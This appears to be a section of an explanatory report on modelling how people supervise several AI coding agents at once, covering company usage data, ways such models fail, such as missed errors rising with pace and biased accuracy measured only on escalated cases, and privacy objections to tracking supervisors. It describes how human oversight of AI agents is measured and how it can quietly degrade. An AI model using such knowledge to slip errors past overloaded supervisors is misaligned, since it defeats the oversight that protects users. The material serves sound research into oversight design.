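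### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies have records of far more supervisors than any experiment can recruit. Johnston and colleagues measured how many Codex agents each user ran at once during a week of June 2026. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran two at once, and most of the others peaked at two. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never ran more than one, and 28.6% reached five or more. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed, who typically ran two to four sessions, were therefore unusual compared with users outside OpenAI.

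Johnston and colleagues counted agents as concurrent only if they worked at the same time for more than 30 seconds. A developer with one agent working and four waiting for answers would count as having one. This measures how busy the agents are, and it can be lowest when the supervisor is most overloaded.

The Anthropic workforce study has a similar limitation. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the study compares agent hours with human hours by assuming a 40-hour week for each person and adding up the running time of agents and any helper agents they start. Six agent hours per human hour therefore does not mean six agents per supervisor. Agents spend 80% of session time waiting, but this includes waiting for new instructions, so some may already have finished. If all of it were treated as delay, an agent that works for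 12 minutes would wait for 48, and the fan-out formula would give an absurd 12/48 + 1 = 1.25 agents per person.

The same study does show supervision taking up more of the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) describes an April 2026 staff survey in which 20% of employees said their work had shifted from doing tasks to managing Claudes, Anthropic's AI agents.

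The company data most useful to a modeller show how supervision changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Selection may explain some of the difference, because people who dislike working this way probably stop before their 750th session.

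Many stops in the data are not safety checks. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. A model that applies one error rate to both kinds of stop would be hard to interpret, since a choice between two reasonable designs may have no wrong answer.

A modeller can use these datasets to choose realistic numbers of agents and requests, but not to estimate the accuracy curve, because none of them includes planted errors.

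### Signs that a model is failing

Throughput can rise while the number of missed errors also rises unnoticed. Suppose one request in ten contains an error, and a developer who answers 16 requests an hour catches 90% of the errors. About one error gets through every six hours. If a new schedule raises the pace to 24 requests an hour and the catch rate falls to 60%, nearly one error gets through every hour, even though the developer answers 50% more requests. Shorter decision times are an early sign of this problem, and extra bugs and repairs are a late one. The catch rate can be measured directly by planting known errors in the requests and counting how many the developer catches.

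A curve that fits only one person predicts that person's results better than a constant does, but predicts everyone else's results worse. This is likely to happen when the team builds the model from the records of its most enthusiastic user. If a curve fitted to the whole group also fails on new people, a constant is safer.

Another failure arises because the system normally measures the supervisor's accuracy only on the cases it escalates. Suppose a supervisor is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. While the system escalates equal numbers of both, measured accuracy is 82.5%. If it then stops escalating easy cases, measured accuracy drops to 70%, although the supervisor has not changed. A system that treats the drop as fatigue will escalate even fewer cases. If this is happening, measured accuracy will shift abruptly when the escalation rule changes. To check, the team can send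 the supervisor a small random sample of all cases, regardless of the rule, and track accuracy on those cases over time.

Supervisors also change their habits once the system adapts to them. If it sends fewer requests to people who answer slowly, some will learn to answer slowly. Others will use the quieter periods to start more agents. In Park and colleagues' threads, developers had other AI agents do a first round of review, which leaves the human with fewer but possibly harder cases. In each case, the model's predictions are good in the first weeks and then get steadily worse. The team can keep the old rule on a few randomly chosen days to check whether the new one still helps, and can refit the curve to recent data.

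### The privacy objection

A model that adapts to a supervisor requires a record of when that person is slow, tired or wrong. Supervisors may object because their employer could use the record against them. Axios reports that some employers already measure AI use in performance reviews. Supervisors who depend on the job may also not feel free to refuse to be recorded.

TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* describes Anthropic's interviews at 58 organisations that use its AI. When managers imposed automation, it raised fears of surveillance and led experts to resist, which sometimes left the automation fragile or abandoned. One executive spoke of a "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which inmates never know if a guard is watching. The interviews were about introducing AI in general, so they do not show how workers would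 react to having their attention measured. But a system that tracks eye movements or logs every mistake seems at least as likely to cause such fears, and people who feel watched may change the behaviour that the model is supposed to predict.

The objection is especially strong for planted errors, because they test people without telling them when. This seems acceptable in a study with volunteers who know that some errors are planted, but as a permanent part of someone's job it would be hard to distinguish from a trap. A team could limit planted errors to agreed periods and withhold the results from managers.

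Aggregating the data only partly protects supervisors' privacy. Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers so that researchers did not have to read users' messages, and published results for large groups. Grouped results are enough for counting agents but not for adapting a schedule to one person, and an average over a team of three reveals a good deal about each member. For individual schedules, the software could keep the record on the supervisor's own computer and send the agents only the estimate they need, such as the expected wait. The supervisor should be able to see that estimate, correct it and turn the tracking off.

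The tests on new people and days can also show how much measurement is necessary. The system has to keep a count of recent requests anyway, and this is much less intrusive than an eye tracker. If the count predicts missed errors just as well, the team has no reason to install the eye tracker.
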